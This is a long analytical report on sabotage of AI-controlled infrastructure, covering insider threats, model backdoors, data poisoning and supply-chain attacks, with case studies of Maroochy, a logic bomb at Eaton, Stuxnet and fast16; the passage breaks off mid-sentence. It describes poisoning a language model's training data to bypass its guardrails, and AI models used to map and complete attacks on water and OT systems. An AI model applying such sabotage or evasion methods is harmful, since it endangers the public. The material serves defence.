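# Deliberate sabotage of AI-controlled infrastructure: insiders, attackers and the security of model updates

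## What AI controls in infrastructure, and what sabotaging it means

Power grids, waterworks, railways and factories run on operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. Sabotaging such a system means deliberately changing it so that the equipment stops or does damage. People have done this to conventional industrial computers for more than two decades. A newer form of sabotage involves systems in which a trained model does part of the work. The model's behaviour comes from numbers set during training, whereas older software follows rules that an engineer wrote. The saboteur may be an outsider who has broken in or an insider who misuses legitimate access. Insiders can be contractors, suppliers or executives as well as employees.

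### A control loop and what a saboteur can change in it

Take a pump that keeps the water pressure steady in one district of a town. A sensor in the main reads the pressure. A controller, which is any device or program that reads sensors and sends commands to equipment, compares the reading with the setpoint, the target value it tries to hold. In industry the usual controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer. Suppose the setpoint is 4.0 bar, the reading is 3.6 bar and the pump runs at 60% of full speed. A simple rule might be:

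new speed = current speed + 25 × (setpoint − reading)

The shortfall is 0.4 bar, so the controller commands 70%. The pump speeds up, the pressure rises, the sensor reports the new value, and the loop repeats.

A trained controller keeps this loop but replaces the rule with a model. The model might take in the last hour of readings, the time of day and the weather forecast, and output a pump speed. How it calculates that speed depends on its weights, which are numbers set by training. Such a model can raise the pressure before the morning peak, while the simple rule can only react to it. However, the model is harder to check. An engineer can judge whether the 25 in the rule is sensible, but a single weight in a large model has no meaning that can be judged this way.

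A saboteur can tamper with four things: the model's weights, the code around the model, the settings and the data. Changing the weights makes the model output a different pump speed for the same readings. The surrounding code fetches the readings, runs the model, caps its output at a safe maximum and passes the command on, so a saboteur can remove the cap without touching the model. The settings include the setpoint, the upper and lower limits and, if the model is a language model, the prompt, which contains its standing written instructions. Doubling the setpoint takes no knowledge of AI, and every component then works correctly towards a harmful target. False data can also cause harm: if the sensor feed shows 2 bar when the pipe is at 5, a correctly working controller will speed the pump up. Corrupting the training records alters the weights the model learns, without the saboteur having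 to open the weight file.

An operator who checks the weight file against an approved copy will therefore catch only one of these changes, and only if the approved copy was sound.

### Where the models sit

On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Australia's cyber security centre and seven partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which maps the uses of AI in such systems. It follows the Purdue model, a standard way of dividing an industrial network into layers, from the machinery at level 0 up to the business offices at levels 4 and 5.

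| Level | What sits there | Uses of AI that the agencies list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, motors | Source of training data; identifying significant deviations |
| 1 | PLCs, and remote terminal units (RTUs), through which a distant control room sees and operates a site | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2 | Control-room software for one process or line | Early signs of equipment trouble, with alerts to operators |
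| 3 | Site-wide supervision and data archives | Maintenance forecasts; recommendations to operators |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Language models and AI agents for workflow; analysis of plant and office data; threat detection |

Predictive models are thus typical near the equipment, and language models in the offices, where they may work on data exported from the plant. The agencies describe both established and potential uses, so the map shows where AI fits but not how common it is. Vendors are also moving models closer to the equipment. Some devices now come with AI built in, and some of those need an internet connection to work. The agencies also expect devices whose AI can modify control. A utility can acquire a model this way without intending to, so the agencies urge operators to demand that vendors disclose AI features and let operators switch them off.

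Their list of risks has ten entries: cybersecurity, data quality, model drift, lack of explainability, operator overload and needless downtime, regulatory compliance, dependency on AI, interoperability, complexity and reliability. Only the first deals directly with tampering. It covers the manipulation of data, models and deployment software to produce wrong outcomes or bypass safety measures. Several of the others would also help a saboteur. Drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as a plant changes, provides an innocent explanation when a model starts making errors. A model that nobody can explain takes longer to diagnose, and staff who are out of practice at running equipment by hand are slower to take over. According to the entry on data quality, gathering a plant's operating data in one place for training also gives an attacker the material for a more precisely aimed attack.

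### Models that advise and models that command

What a compromised model can do depends heavily on whether its output goes to a person or directly to equipment such as a pump. CISA and its partners call the first kind of system passive and the second active. A passive system's recommendations can go through the plant's ordinary procedure for approving changes. CISA and its partners warn that problems in an active system can escalate before operators know about them. They advise operators to limit active control without a human in the loop and to keep the ability to return to conventional automation or manual operation.

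Limiting an AI to advising operators offers less protection than it seems to. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review from Australia's science agency CSIRO, describe a hypothetical assistant that helps a transmission operator triage incidents but has no authority over any switch. An adversary compromises a model update or one of the documents the assistant draws on, and the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. The operator, tired and short of time and information, accepts it because it looks like correct procedure. Nothing in the example requires unusual technology.

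Nobody seems to have measured well how common it is for AI to command equipment directly. Deloitte found that 18% of the manufacturers it surveyed used "physical AI / closed-loop systems", against 42% for machine learning and 40% for generative and agentic AI. The 18% figure combines different kinds of system, and it covers manufacturers, while a figure for utilities would be more relevant to sabotage. Control Global's *Energy, chemicals industries race to fully automate* reports a much higher number from a Schneider Electric study, whose 400 participants rated their current autonomy at 3.52 out of 5 on average. Chemical Processing's *How Close Is the Chemical Industry to True Autonomy?* describes the scale, which starts with plants where people make every decision. Basic control systems with no trained model already reach level 2, so the 3.52 measures automation in general and can't be used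 to estimate the use of AI.

Suppliers' own accounts suggest that industrial AI mostly advises operators. Emerson's *Industrial AI Is Improving Operator Decision‑Making Without Taking Control* (2026) holds that the most valuable industrial applications today support operators without removing them from control. Emerson sells control systems, so this is partly marketing, but a vendor with many customers using AI for closed-loop control would have a reason to advertise them. Some AI systems do issue commands. SANS's *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026), a security training organisation's announcement of survey findings, lists among its topics the exposure from cloud-connected AI with write-back access, meaning that the AI can change values in a control system as well as read them.

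In a survey published in July 2026 by Nozomi Networks, which sells OT security products, only 11.9% of respondents had drawn up and checked a formal list of the AI decisions that could affect machinery, safety systems or plant operations. Just over a third reported controls against manipulation of their AI tools and models, and 7.6% were very confident in those controls because someone had tested them. If most operators have no such list, outsiders' estimates of how many models issue commands will be guesswork for some time.

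### Five questions that define a threat

A usable threat model specifies who acts, what access they have, what they alter, what triggers the harm, and what the effect is. In the water district, for example, a contractor might use a maintenance account to alter the weights in the next model update so that mains burst when demand falls sharply at night. Changing any one of these details changes the defence needed. A trial on one pump would expose an altered model that misbehaved from the first minute before it reached the other pumps, but would miss one that misbehaved only under a rare condition.

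Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, rank states as the most likely attackers of AI models and insiders as moderately likely. They single out executives, who can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review of their own conduct. They also mention junior engineers, who have direct access to the training data and weights and little supervision. They do not count financially motivated criminals among the main suspects, because theft and ransom pay better than sabotage. These judgements concern the most advanced general-purpose models, and a utility's pump controller may attract different attackers.

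A saboteur's access can be a login, a place in the training pipeline, or control of something the target trusts and installs. An attack through the last of these is a supply-chain attack. The harm may start at once or wait for a trigger. Code that waits for a date or set condition is a logic bomb. Hidden behaviour in code or a model that is triggered by a chosen input is a backdoor. The trigger can also be a remote command. A description of the effect should state the physical harm, such as lost pressure, a tripped turbine or a flooded treatment plant, and the number of sites affected, since one altered model may run in many places.

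Theft, accident and trickery all resemble sabotage but need different remedies. Information security separates confidentiality, integrity and availability. Banerjee and Aarne place theft of weights under confidentiality and tampering under integrity, which means that nobody has changed data, code or a model without authority. Copying the pressure model doesn't interrupt the water supply, though a stolen copy could help someone plan a later attack. A mistyped setpoint or a model that has drifted can burst a main just as sabotage can. Investigators may never be able to tell accident from sabotage by the physical evidence, so they need logs of who changed what.

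An attacker can trick a model without changing it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes prompt injection, where an attacker manipulates an AI system through malicious inputs, from tampering, where someone interferes with a system's development to alter how it behaves once deployed. Corrupted databases and components compromised before deployment fall between the two. The distinction is less clear when the attack involves data. Someone who recalibrates the pressure sensor and someone who sends a cleverly worded maintenance ticket to a language model both feed the model something false, but the first has altered part of the plant, while the second has only used an input channel that was already open. The practical test is whether the attacker needed authority over the system or only a way to send it input.

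### Degrading a model and subverting it

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on integrity into model sabotage, which makes the model worse at its job, and model subversion, which embeds behaviour that makes the model serve the attacker. Both are sabotage in the ordinary sense of the word, so "degrading" and "subverting" are clearer names.

A degraded pressure controller holds the pressure badly, so complaints come in, the energy bill rises, and an operator eventually switches to manual control. A subverted controller may work well for two years and fail only when its trigger appears. Banerjee and Aarne therefore think performance monitoring can catch degradation relatively easily. They also think some methods of sabotage are easier to detect than others. Random changes to the model's weights cause a sudden jump in its error, which shows up against the records developers keep during training,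 and weights crudely set to zero are easy to see. Poisoned training data leave no such sign, because the bad behaviour becomes part of what the model has learned. An attacker can also train a bad model elsewhere and swap it in for the good one. The defence against this is a checksum, which is a short fingerprint computed from the file, together with signed records of where each version came from.

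This optimism about degradation assumes conditions that an AI company meets but a waterworks may not. A utility that receives a finished model from a supplier may have neither the training records nor a good benchmark, and a pump can do damage before anyone notices that performance has slipped. The most sophisticated forms of subversion matter less in models that run close to the equipment. Banerjee and Aarne's worst case is a "secret loyalty", in which a model schemes for its attacker across many situations without needing a trigger. They think current models lack this ability, and a small predictive model in a PLC cannot do it at all. Such a model could still contain an ordinary backdoor, and researchers have repeatedly produced backdoors in the laboratory.

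Experts disagree about whether tampering with AI is feasible outside the laboratory. Bengio and colleagues write that its feasibility in practice "has not been established", and report that some researchers expect security measures to suffice. Banerjee and Aarne say attacks on AI integrity are already happening. They cite a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who in 2025 planted text in public code repositories that the Chinese language model DeepSeek R1 used for training, which let users get past its safety guardrails. If their account is right, one person can get a crude trigger into a major model, but planting one that opens a particular valve would be much harder.

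### What the public record holds

A news search in October 2026 found no public case of anyone deliberately altering a trained controller to disrupt infrastructure. This is weak evidence that none has occurred, because it was a single search that did not cover incident databases, and utilities have little reason to publicize such an event. The search did find many attacks on conventional equipment and a growing number of attackers who use AI as a tool.

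In August 2026 five US agencies warned that attackers were using AI to write scripts against internet-exposed Siemens PLCs, according to Help Net Security's *US agencies warn of AI-powered attacks on Siemens industrial controllers* (2026). A few weeks earlier, a coordinated attack had hit OT systems at more than 30 community water utilities in Minnesota. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* describes how an intruder in the office network of the water utility serving Monterrey, Mexico, used Claude and GPT models to look for a route to its controls. The security firm Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached them. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) describes a later trial by the consultancy Booz Allen, in which AI models met all eight attack objectives on a test plant with real controllers.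 In one run they went from the perimeter to the control zone in just over 16 minutes, with a person approving each step before anything physical happened. The same article reports attacks on water utilities in at least seven US states over six months, and one that took a British gas-turbine plant offline for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed any of those attacks to AI.

In all of these cases, the target was a conventional system, and any AI involved was a tool of the attacker. Research also focuses more on the use of AI in attack and defence than on attacks against AI. Of the sources that Thapa and colleagues coded, 157 cover new attack and defence capabilities, 65 cover ways to compromise data, models and their supply chains, and 23 cover how a failure spreads from one system to another (a source can count more than once).

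Conventional cases are still the best evidence available, because most of the loop, including the sensor, the pump, the maintenance account and the update channel, stays the same when a model replaces the rule. SANS reports that some attackers have moved from broad scanning to studying how commands originate, travel and affect equipment. That knowledge remains useful whichever program computes the command. Booz Allen's models got in mostly through default passwords and the devices' own protocols.

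Knowledge of industrial processes has been scarce among attackers. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) draws on a review by the security company Kaspersky of roughly forty industrial incidents from the second quarter of 2026. An intruder at an Israeli food producer destroyed the refrigeration compressors by forcing valves open, which required an understanding of refrigeration. ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants, had a working spreading mechanism, but its developers never finished the part that would have operated a valve. A trained AI controller already encodes a good deal about how its plant responds, and its training data hold more. Attackers may therefore need less knowledge of their own, though no public attack has yet shown this.

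The comparison is also weak on recovery. After an attack on a PLC, engineers can read the program line by line or reload a version they trust. If someone poisoned a model's training data before its first release, every backup of the model contains the fault.

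## Maroochy Water, 2000: a contractor with the controls

In early 2000 a former contractor disrupted the sewage system of Maroochy Shire, in Queensland, Australia, by sending false radio messages to its pumping stations. Abrams and Weiss, in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, describe it as the first widely known malicious break-in to a control system. Their account is unusually detailed for an attack on a utility because it draws on the court record.

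Maroochy Shire lies about 100 kilometres north of Brisbane and had around 120,000 residents. Its sewers depended on 142 pumping stations. At each one, a contractor called Hunter Watertech had installed a PDS Compact 500, a small computer that served as a remote terminal unit. The computer started and stopped the pumps, using analogue two-way radio to receive instructions from a control centre and send back alarms and other data.

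Vitek Boden had been Hunter Watertech's site supervisor on the project for about two years when he resigned in December 1999. He asked the council for a job. The council told him to enquire again later, and in January it turned him down. Abrams and Weiss say he decided to get even with both organisations.

### What Boden kept

When police searched Boden's car that April, they found a PDS Compact 500, a laptop, a two-way radio set to the frequencies of the shire's repeater stations, and the cables to connect them. Serial numbers tied the radio and the PDS unit to Hunter Watertech. The laptop held a program written by Hunter Watertech whose only practical use was to change the settings of the company's PDS units. Boden's knowledge mattered as much as his equipment. Witnesses at the trial said the intruder knew the system in more detail than the council's own technical staff were likely to.

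Every pumping station had a numerical address, and Boden could program his own unit to use any of them. The network did not check whether a message labelled as coming from station 14 had really come from there. Between 28 February and 23 April he drove around the area at least 46 times, issuing commands. Pumps failed to run when they should have, alarms did not reach the central computer, and some stations lost contact with it. The council had to send technicians across the system to fix the affected stations.

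Boden changed settings with a maintenance program that Hunter Watertech had built for that purpose, so he did not need to write malware.

### Ten weeks of faults

The faults began on 9 February. Robert Stringfellow, the civil engineer in charge of the shire's water supply and sewage, later recalled that it was easier at first to blame errors in the installation. Staff reinstalled all the software and checked the system, but the stations' settings kept changing in ways the system could not have produced by itself. Reinstalling did not help because Boden could still send new settings to a clean machine.

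Hunter Watertech then assigned an employee named Yager to the problem, and he began recording all the radio traffic. The messages corrupting the system seemed to come from station 14. Yager went there, found the station working properly and saw no sign of tampering. He renumbered the real station 14 as station 3, so that any further message from "14" had to be false. On 16 March, five weeks after the first faults, he exchanged messages with the false station and blocked it for a while. His own computer then briefly lost access to the network, and the intruder switched to address 1.

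The attacks continued for another five weeks. On the evening of 23 April, an intruder using address 4 disabled the alarms at four pumping stations. Roughly an hour later, at about 10 pm, police stopped Boden's car. The PDS unit inside was set to address 4.

Accounts differ on why police stopped him. Abrams and Weiss describe a chance traffic stop in their overview, but in their detailed narrative he was a suspect already under surveillance. Computerwoche's *Utility hack led to security overhaul* reports that private investigators hired by the water utility told police where he was. The surveillance version is more credible because it comes with the trial evidence and fits with the investigators' involvement.

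Much of the proof came from the laptop. Someone had run the configuration program on it at least 31 times between 7 and 19 April, and its start-up and shut-down times matched the attacks in Yager's log. Boden argued that some of the messages could have come from a malfunction or from mistakes by council employees. He pointed to three identical messages sent on one day from three different addresses, only one of which the prosecution blamed on him. Two engineers answered that maintenance staff had sent the other two while trying to repair the damage. The repairs and the attack had left almost the same traces, and telling them apart took people who knew the system well.

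The court record at Queensland Judgments lists convictions on 26 counts of using a restricted computer with intent to cause detriment or damage, one count of a more serious form of that offence, one of causing serious environmental harm and two of stealing. Boden received two years in prison. His appeal partly succeeded, although Abrams and Weiss report that it failed. In May 2002 the Court of Appeal considered whether the evidence, which included Boden's laptop, supported the jury's verdicts. It set aside six of the computer counts but left the sentence unchanged.

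Abrams and Weiss put the spill at 800,000 litres of raw sewage, which ran into parks, rivers and the grounds of a Hyatt Regency hotel. Tofino Security's *Case Profile* puts it at up to one million litres and describes more than 500 metres of polluted open drain in a residential area. Marine life died, and the clean-up took days. The lower figure is about 2% of the sewage the shire treated on an average day, so the harm came more from where the sewage went than from how much was spilled.

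### Which safeguards were missing

Neither the council nor Hunter Watertech had any cyber security policies or procedures, and the system had no defences for Boden to overcome. Their contract did not adequately cover security, including vetting Hunter Watertech's staff and protecting against disgruntled ones. Abrams and Weiss see the main lesson of the case as that Boden was an insider even though the council never employed him. Vetting and supervising only the council's own employees would have missed him.

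Abrams and Weiss compare the attack with a catalogue of security controls that the US government requires for federal systems, and find that the catalogue addresses everything Boden did. The most direct remedy is to make each device prove its identity before the network accepts its messages, but Boden's PDS unit was genuine. If the proof had been a secret key stored inside each unit, his would have passed until someone noticed the unit was missing and cancelled its key. Authentication therefore depends on keeping a list of equipment and checking it when a contractor leaves. Abrams and Weiss concede that an adversary as determined and knowledgeable as Boden might have defeated the controls they recommend.

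### A logic bomb that waited for a dismissal

Boden attacked after he had left his job, and he had to be within radio range. A programmer can prepare the damage while still employed and leave it to happen later, as Davis Lu did at Eaton, an electrical equipment maker where he was a software developer from 2007 to 2019. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced*, he began sabotaging the company's systems after a reorganisation in 2018 reduced his responsibilities and access.

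By August 2019 Lu had planted several pieces of code. Some ran endless loops that used up the servers' resources until the servers crashed or hung, and others deleted colleagues' profile files. The most damaging was a logic bomb that monitored Lu's entry in Active Directory, the company's central register of user accounts, and would lock out everyone else if the company disabled his account. On 9 September 2019 the company put him on leave and asked for his laptop, and thousands of users around the world lost access. *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Ohio, gives that day as the date of his termination. Leave seems more likely, because both releases date the end of his employment to October.

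Lu had named the code "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory", which made it easy to connect with him. His search history showed that he had looked up how to gain higher privileges, hide processes and delete files quickly, and on the day he had to hand in his laptop he deleted encrypted data from it. TweakTown's *Developer sentenced to prison after nuking corporate network with revenge malware* adds that he uploaded the code with his company credentials, which would have made it simple to trace, but the article confuses two of his programs and is weak evidence. Neither of the prosecutors' releases explains how investigators first suspected him. A jury convicted Lu in March 2025, and in August a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. The company lost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

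Lu's code disrupted a corporate computer network, and prosecutors do not mention any effect on machinery, but its trigger matters for infrastructure. Closing a departing employee's account is a basic security measure, and Lu made it the signal for the attack. Testing the software under normal and extreme workloads would not have set the code off, because it responded to a personnel decision. Engineers could likewise test a trained pump controller against every combination of pressure and demand without finding similar code placed around it. They would have to read the surrounding code to find it.

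### What 49 known cases show

Boden and Lu both held technical posts and had a grievance about their work. Keeney, Cappelli and colleagues (2005) found the same pattern in *Insider Threat Study*, which examined 49 incidents of insider sabotage in the United States between 1996 and 2002. The researchers came from the US Secret Service and from CERT, a computer security programme at Carnegie Mellon University. They found the cases in news and court databases and in Secret Service files, then traced each one backwards from the damage to the moment when the insider first had the idea.

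Of the insiders, 86% had technical jobs, most often as system administrators or programmers. Employers had given 57% administrator rights when hiring them, and another 33% some other privileged access. By the time of the attack, 59% were former employees or contractors, and only 43% still had authorised access. About a quarter had left but could still get in because nobody had disabled their access. Shared passwords were another way in. The researchers could establish what happened to shared passwords after the insider left in 26 cases, and in 65% of those cases the organisation had not changed them. Most insiders (61%) used only simple methods that needed little skill, such as ordinary user commands.

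Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84% of cases. A particular event, most often a dismissal, usually preceded the attack. Four in five insiders had already drawn attention at work for conduct such as lateness, arguments or poor performance. In 31% of cases someone else, usually a co-worker, knew something about the plan or the attack. People outside the security staff detected 71% of the incidents, and most came to light only when data looked wrong or a system stopped working.

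Keeney and colleagues rightly warn that their cases may not be representative. The sample includes only recognised sabotage, and 90% of the insiders faced criminal charges. If Yager had accepted a faulty radio as the explanation, Boden's attacks would never have entered a database of this kind. Insiders skilled enough to make damage look like wear are missing, so the true population may be more competent than the sample. The study is also less useful to utilities because 63% of the organisations were in information and telecommunications, and none were in energy, water or transport.

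The study has no comparison group of employees who never sabotaged anything, so its 80% figure does not measure how well the warning signs distinguish saboteurs from other workers. Suppose that one worker in a company of 10,000 is a saboteur, and that 10% of the others are also sometimes late or quarrelsome. (Both numbers are invented.) If saboteurs show the signs 80% of the time, a manager who investigated everyone with the signs would investigate about 1,000 innocent people and have an 80% chance of including the saboteur. The signs cannot identify a saboteur, but they may justify a conversation or a prompt review of someone's access.

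A collection of known cases also cannot show how common insider sabotage is. That would require counting all incidents, including hidden ones, and all the people or organisations at risk. *The "Big Picture" of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures* (Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak, 2008) reports 54 cases of sabotage among 150 insider crimes, but this gives only sabotage's share of the crimes that came to light. MRO, which oversees the reliability of the grid in central North America, rates the danger as high in its risk assessment *Malicious Insider Threat*. This is an expert judgement about what could happen, and it may be correct even if such attacks are very rare.

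### A simulated grid

Without such counts, researchers can build a model and choose the probabilities themselves. Homeland Security News Wire's *How Insider Threats Reshape Cybersecurity Risks in Power Grids* describes a model of this kind for power transmission, built by researchers from Michigan Technological University and the University of Michigan-Dearborn. The model lists the states the system can be in and the probabilities of moving between them. The researchers use these to estimate how likely each state is in the long run, and weigh that against how bad the state would be.

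In a much simpler version, a substation is either sound or compromised. Each month, attackers have a 1% chance of compromising a sound substation, and operators have a 20% chance of restoring a compromised one. In the long run, the substation is compromised 1/(1 + 20) of the time, or 4.8%. If the 1% estimate should have been 2%, the result becomes 2/(2 + 20), or 9.1%.

In the researchers' model, an insider, or an outsider with inside help, reaches the most damaging states in fewer and more probable steps than an outsider working alone. A short attack that is hard to observe can therefore be riskier than a long one that is easy to detect. Maroochy fits this description because Boden started with everything he needed to send commands directly to the pumping stations.

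The researchers compared several safeguards:

- network segmentation on "zero-trust" lines, which divides a network into zones and checks every connection between them;
- privileged access workstations, which are separate computers reserved for administrators' work;
- intrusion detection combined with central analysis of security logs;
- validation of firmware before a device runs it.

Segmentation performed best overall. It cut the modelled exposure to cyber compromise by 68.55%, but lowered the combined risk score by only 7.6% because that score also covers other kinds of risk, some of which segmentation reduced much less. Privileged workstations mainly reduced the modelled exposure from the coupling of computers and physical equipment, by 45.58%. No single measure substantially reduced every major risk.

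All of these percentages follow from the model's assumptions. The ranking of segmentation holds under "balanced risk weighting", and the preferred safeguard changed with the assumed mix of outsiders, insiders and attacks through suppliers. No one can determine that mix from the record of known cases. The second decimal place in 68.55% reflects the precision of the calculation, and no utility should expect that reduction on its own network. The more useful finding is that a measure can be very good at keeping intruders out and still do little about what happens once someone is inside. At Maroochy, a barrier between the council's offices and its pumps would not have stopped a man who was transmitting on the pumps' own radio channel.

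Official advice has moved in a similar direction. CISA's 2026 *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* now focuses more on access control, according to FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access*. Its writer, an executive at Illumio, considers it essential to train staff to recognise and report worrying behaviour, but he says organisations should also limit what any trusted account can reach. His emphasis on segmentation is unsurprising, since Illumio sells segmentation software. He extends the argument to AI agents, which also hold legitimate access that someone can misuse. In a survey he cites by a US counterintelligence agency, 44% of organisations had little or no view of what their agents were doing.

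### Changing the limits of a trained controller

Boden's method would work against a plant run by a trained model and would require no knowledge of machine learning. Suppose the pump controller holds a district's water pressure at 4 bar, the code around the model blocks any command that would raise the pressure above 5 bar, and an alarm sounds at the same level. An insider with a maintenance login changes the target to 8 bar and moves both the limit and the alarm to 9. The model then raises the pressure to 8 bar without setting off the alarm. Someone who can edit the settings has no reason to attempt the much harder task of retraining the model to misbehave.

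Two of the safeguards that Maroochy lacked apply here with little change. The controller should accept new limits only from an authenticated person and device, and a second person should approve them. Second-person approval also matters inside AI companies. Fixed limits in separate equipment, which the maintenance login cannot reach, would protect the pipes even if both safeguards failed.

Finding the culprit could be harder with a trained controller than it was in 2000. Yager could recognise a false message because he knew what each pumping station ought to send. A trained controller may change the pump speed because of a weather forecast or a pattern in last week's demand, so an odd command is weaker evidence of interference. An investigator would depend much more on the log of changes, which has to be stored where the person making a change cannot edit it. Maroochy's equipment kept no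 adequate log, and Yager had to make his own by listening to the radio.

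## Stuxnet and fast16: wrong results behind normal readings

At Maroochy, stopped pumps and odd radio messages revealed the sabotage. Two pieces of malware written a few years later left far fewer clues. Stuxnet changed how centrifuges ran at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant while the values available to operators stayed normal. Fast16, which researchers first described publicly in April 2026, changed the results of engineering simulation programs. Neither attack involved a trained model, but both falsified a system's results and much of the evidence that could have exposed the sabotage.

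### Stuxnet's attack on gas pressure

The plant at Natanz enriched uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in thousands of centrifuges, linked in groups of 164 called cascades. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reconstructs the Stuxnet attack from the malware's code and from photographs and film of the plant. Iran's centrifuge, the IR-1, was an obsolete design that broke constantly, so a protection system isolated any centrifuge that vibrated too much by shutting the valves around it. Isolating several neighbouring centrifuges raised the gas pressure, so each stage of a cascade also had an exhaust valve that opened when the pressure passed a setpoint.

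The oldest known version of Stuxnet attacked this protection system. Researchers at the security company Symantec, McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, in *Stuxnet 0.5*, found that it was in development by November 2005 and in circulation by November 2007. It infected the Siemens controllers that ran the protection system, each of which served up to 984 centrifuges. Inside the controller, the malicious code sat between the plant's own program and the signals from sensors and to valves. It passed those signals on unchanged until a particular combination of process conditions arose. Then the attack ran as follows:

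1. The code recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values.
2. It played the recording in a loop to the controller's own program, and the same values reached the control-room screens and alarms.
3. It closed valves at both ends of each affected cascade, so gas could flow in but not out.
4. It kept the exhaust valves shut. Langner assumes, with some uncertainty, that it did so by falsifying the calibration of the pressure sensors, which made the pressure controllers treat any pressure as normal.
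5. It broke off before the damage became catastrophic, probably on the evidence of vibration sensors.

The plant's program kept running throughout, but it worked from false inputs and its commands no longer reached the valves. Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5*, a summary of the same research, adds that operators could not change the valve settings during an attack. The evidence for the replay is strong because two teams found it. Langner published the finding in November 2010, and according to The Langner Group's *Matching Langner's Stuxnet analysis and Symantec's dossier update* (2011), Symantec confirmed it three months later.

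The attack's purpose is less certain than its mechanism. Letting the pressure rise until the gas solidified would have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once, and Iranian engineers would soon have found the cause. Langner therefore concludes that the attackers wanted to strain the rotors so that they would break early, though not necessarily during an attack. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) similarly describes the valve attack as able to damage many centrifuges without arousing suspicion.

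### Stuxnet's attack on rotor speed

In 2009 the attackers switched to a simpler method. The new version infected the controllers that set the speed of the centrifuge motors. It ordered an increase from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for fifteen minutes. About a month later it ordered the rotors slowed to 120 revolutions per minute and brought back up, which took fifty minutes. The IR-1 normally spins faster than several critical speeds at which its rotor vibrates, and the rotor can break each time it passes through one of them.

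During these attacks the controller's own program stopped. That program normally updated the speed values in the memory that control-room software reads, so any display would have kept showing the last values from before the attack. Rotor speed barely changes in normal running, so a frozen reading would have looked normal.

This version did not use the 21-second recording, although an article in Communications of the ACM describes Stuxnet as playing back recorded data while it sped the motors up and slowed them down. Langner calls that account the most common technical misconception about the malware. The distinction matters for defence because a simple check that the controller's program is still running would expose frozen values but would have missed the pressure attack, when the program ran normally on false data.

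Langner thinks the malware reached Natanz through contractors who carried infected laptops and USB sticks into the plant and connected them to its most important systems. Like Boden, they had legitimate access through an outside firm, but unlike him, they didn't know they were part of an attack.

### How much damage Stuxnet did

Nobody has published how many controllers Stuxnet infected, so estimates of the damage rest on inspection reports from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) infers from these reports that Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 broken centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. The plant had 8,692 centrifuges at its peak. Officials close to the IAEA put the ordinary failure rate at up to 10% a year, or up to about 220 failures in three months at a plant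 of that size. Losing about 1,000 in a short period was unusual, even at Natanz.

The evidence that Stuxnet broke centrifuges at Natanz is circumstantial. The malware's code contains a normal motor frequency of 1,064 hertz, the same figure a government official had given for the IR-1 centrifuge in 2008. However, Albright and his co-authors could not confirm that Natanz used the types of motor power supply the code targets. The motors may also never have reached the speeds the code set, because each attack lasted only minutes. A batch of badly made centrifuges could also explain the breakages, but not why the centrifuges ran for months before breaking. President Ahmadinejad admitted that software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges", but the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said his staff had stopped the virus before it did any harm.

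Experts disagree more about how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme. Langner estimates the delay at two years, but he also writes that the outcome at the plant is unclear and that the problems of 2009 could have had another cause. Production of enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, when the damage should have been at its worst, and stayed at the higher level for months. Iran also had spare centrifuges. In the summer of 2010, it was running about 4,000 and had another 5,000 in stock.

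Rising output doesn't rule out a delay, because output might have risen faster without the attack. Albright and colleagues point out that production stayed far below what the centrifuges could in theory achieve, and that Iran was using more gas for each unit of enriched uranium. But the IR-1 had performed badly before Stuxnet, so any estimate of what Iran would otherwise have produced is largely guesswork. The figure of 1,000 centrifuges has better support than the figure of two years.

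### What the code of fast16 does

*fast16* (2026), by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, describes a set of programs with compilation dates in the summer of 2005. One program uses weak administrator passwords to copy the malware to other Windows computers on the same network. It does not install itself on a machine that has any of 18 security products. Another component, a driver that Windows loads at start-up, sits between the computer's programs and its disk.

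When a user starts a program, the driver compares the program's instructions with 101 patterns as they are read from the disk. Where a pattern matches, the driver changes the instructions in memory. Most changes redirect the program, but one inserts a block of arithmetic that rescales numbers the program has calculated. The program file on the disk stays as the vendor supplied it, so its checksum would still match the vendor's if an engineer checked it on a clean computer.

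SentinelLABS searched a large collection of software from the period for the same patterns, and fewer than ten files matched two or more. The best matches were the crash and explosion simulator LS-DYNA, the structural analysis program PKPM and the water modelling program MOHID. The researchers could not tell which one the attackers had meant to alter, or why.

Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), an independent analysis published within days, explains how the inserted code changes values. The code leaves values below a threshold unchanged, reduces values above it linearly, and returns a constant beyond a second threshold. The settings include the numbers 19, 48 and 60, but the code does not give their unit. Reversemode guessed that the target was a simulation of how materials bend and break, and that the altered results would lead engineers to think a part was stronger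 than it was.

Symantec's *Fast16* later supplied the physics. It confirmed that the patterns fit LS-DYNA and a similar program, AUTODYN, and identified the quantity in the thresholds as density. In two of the malware's three mechanisms, the tampering begins only under these conditions:

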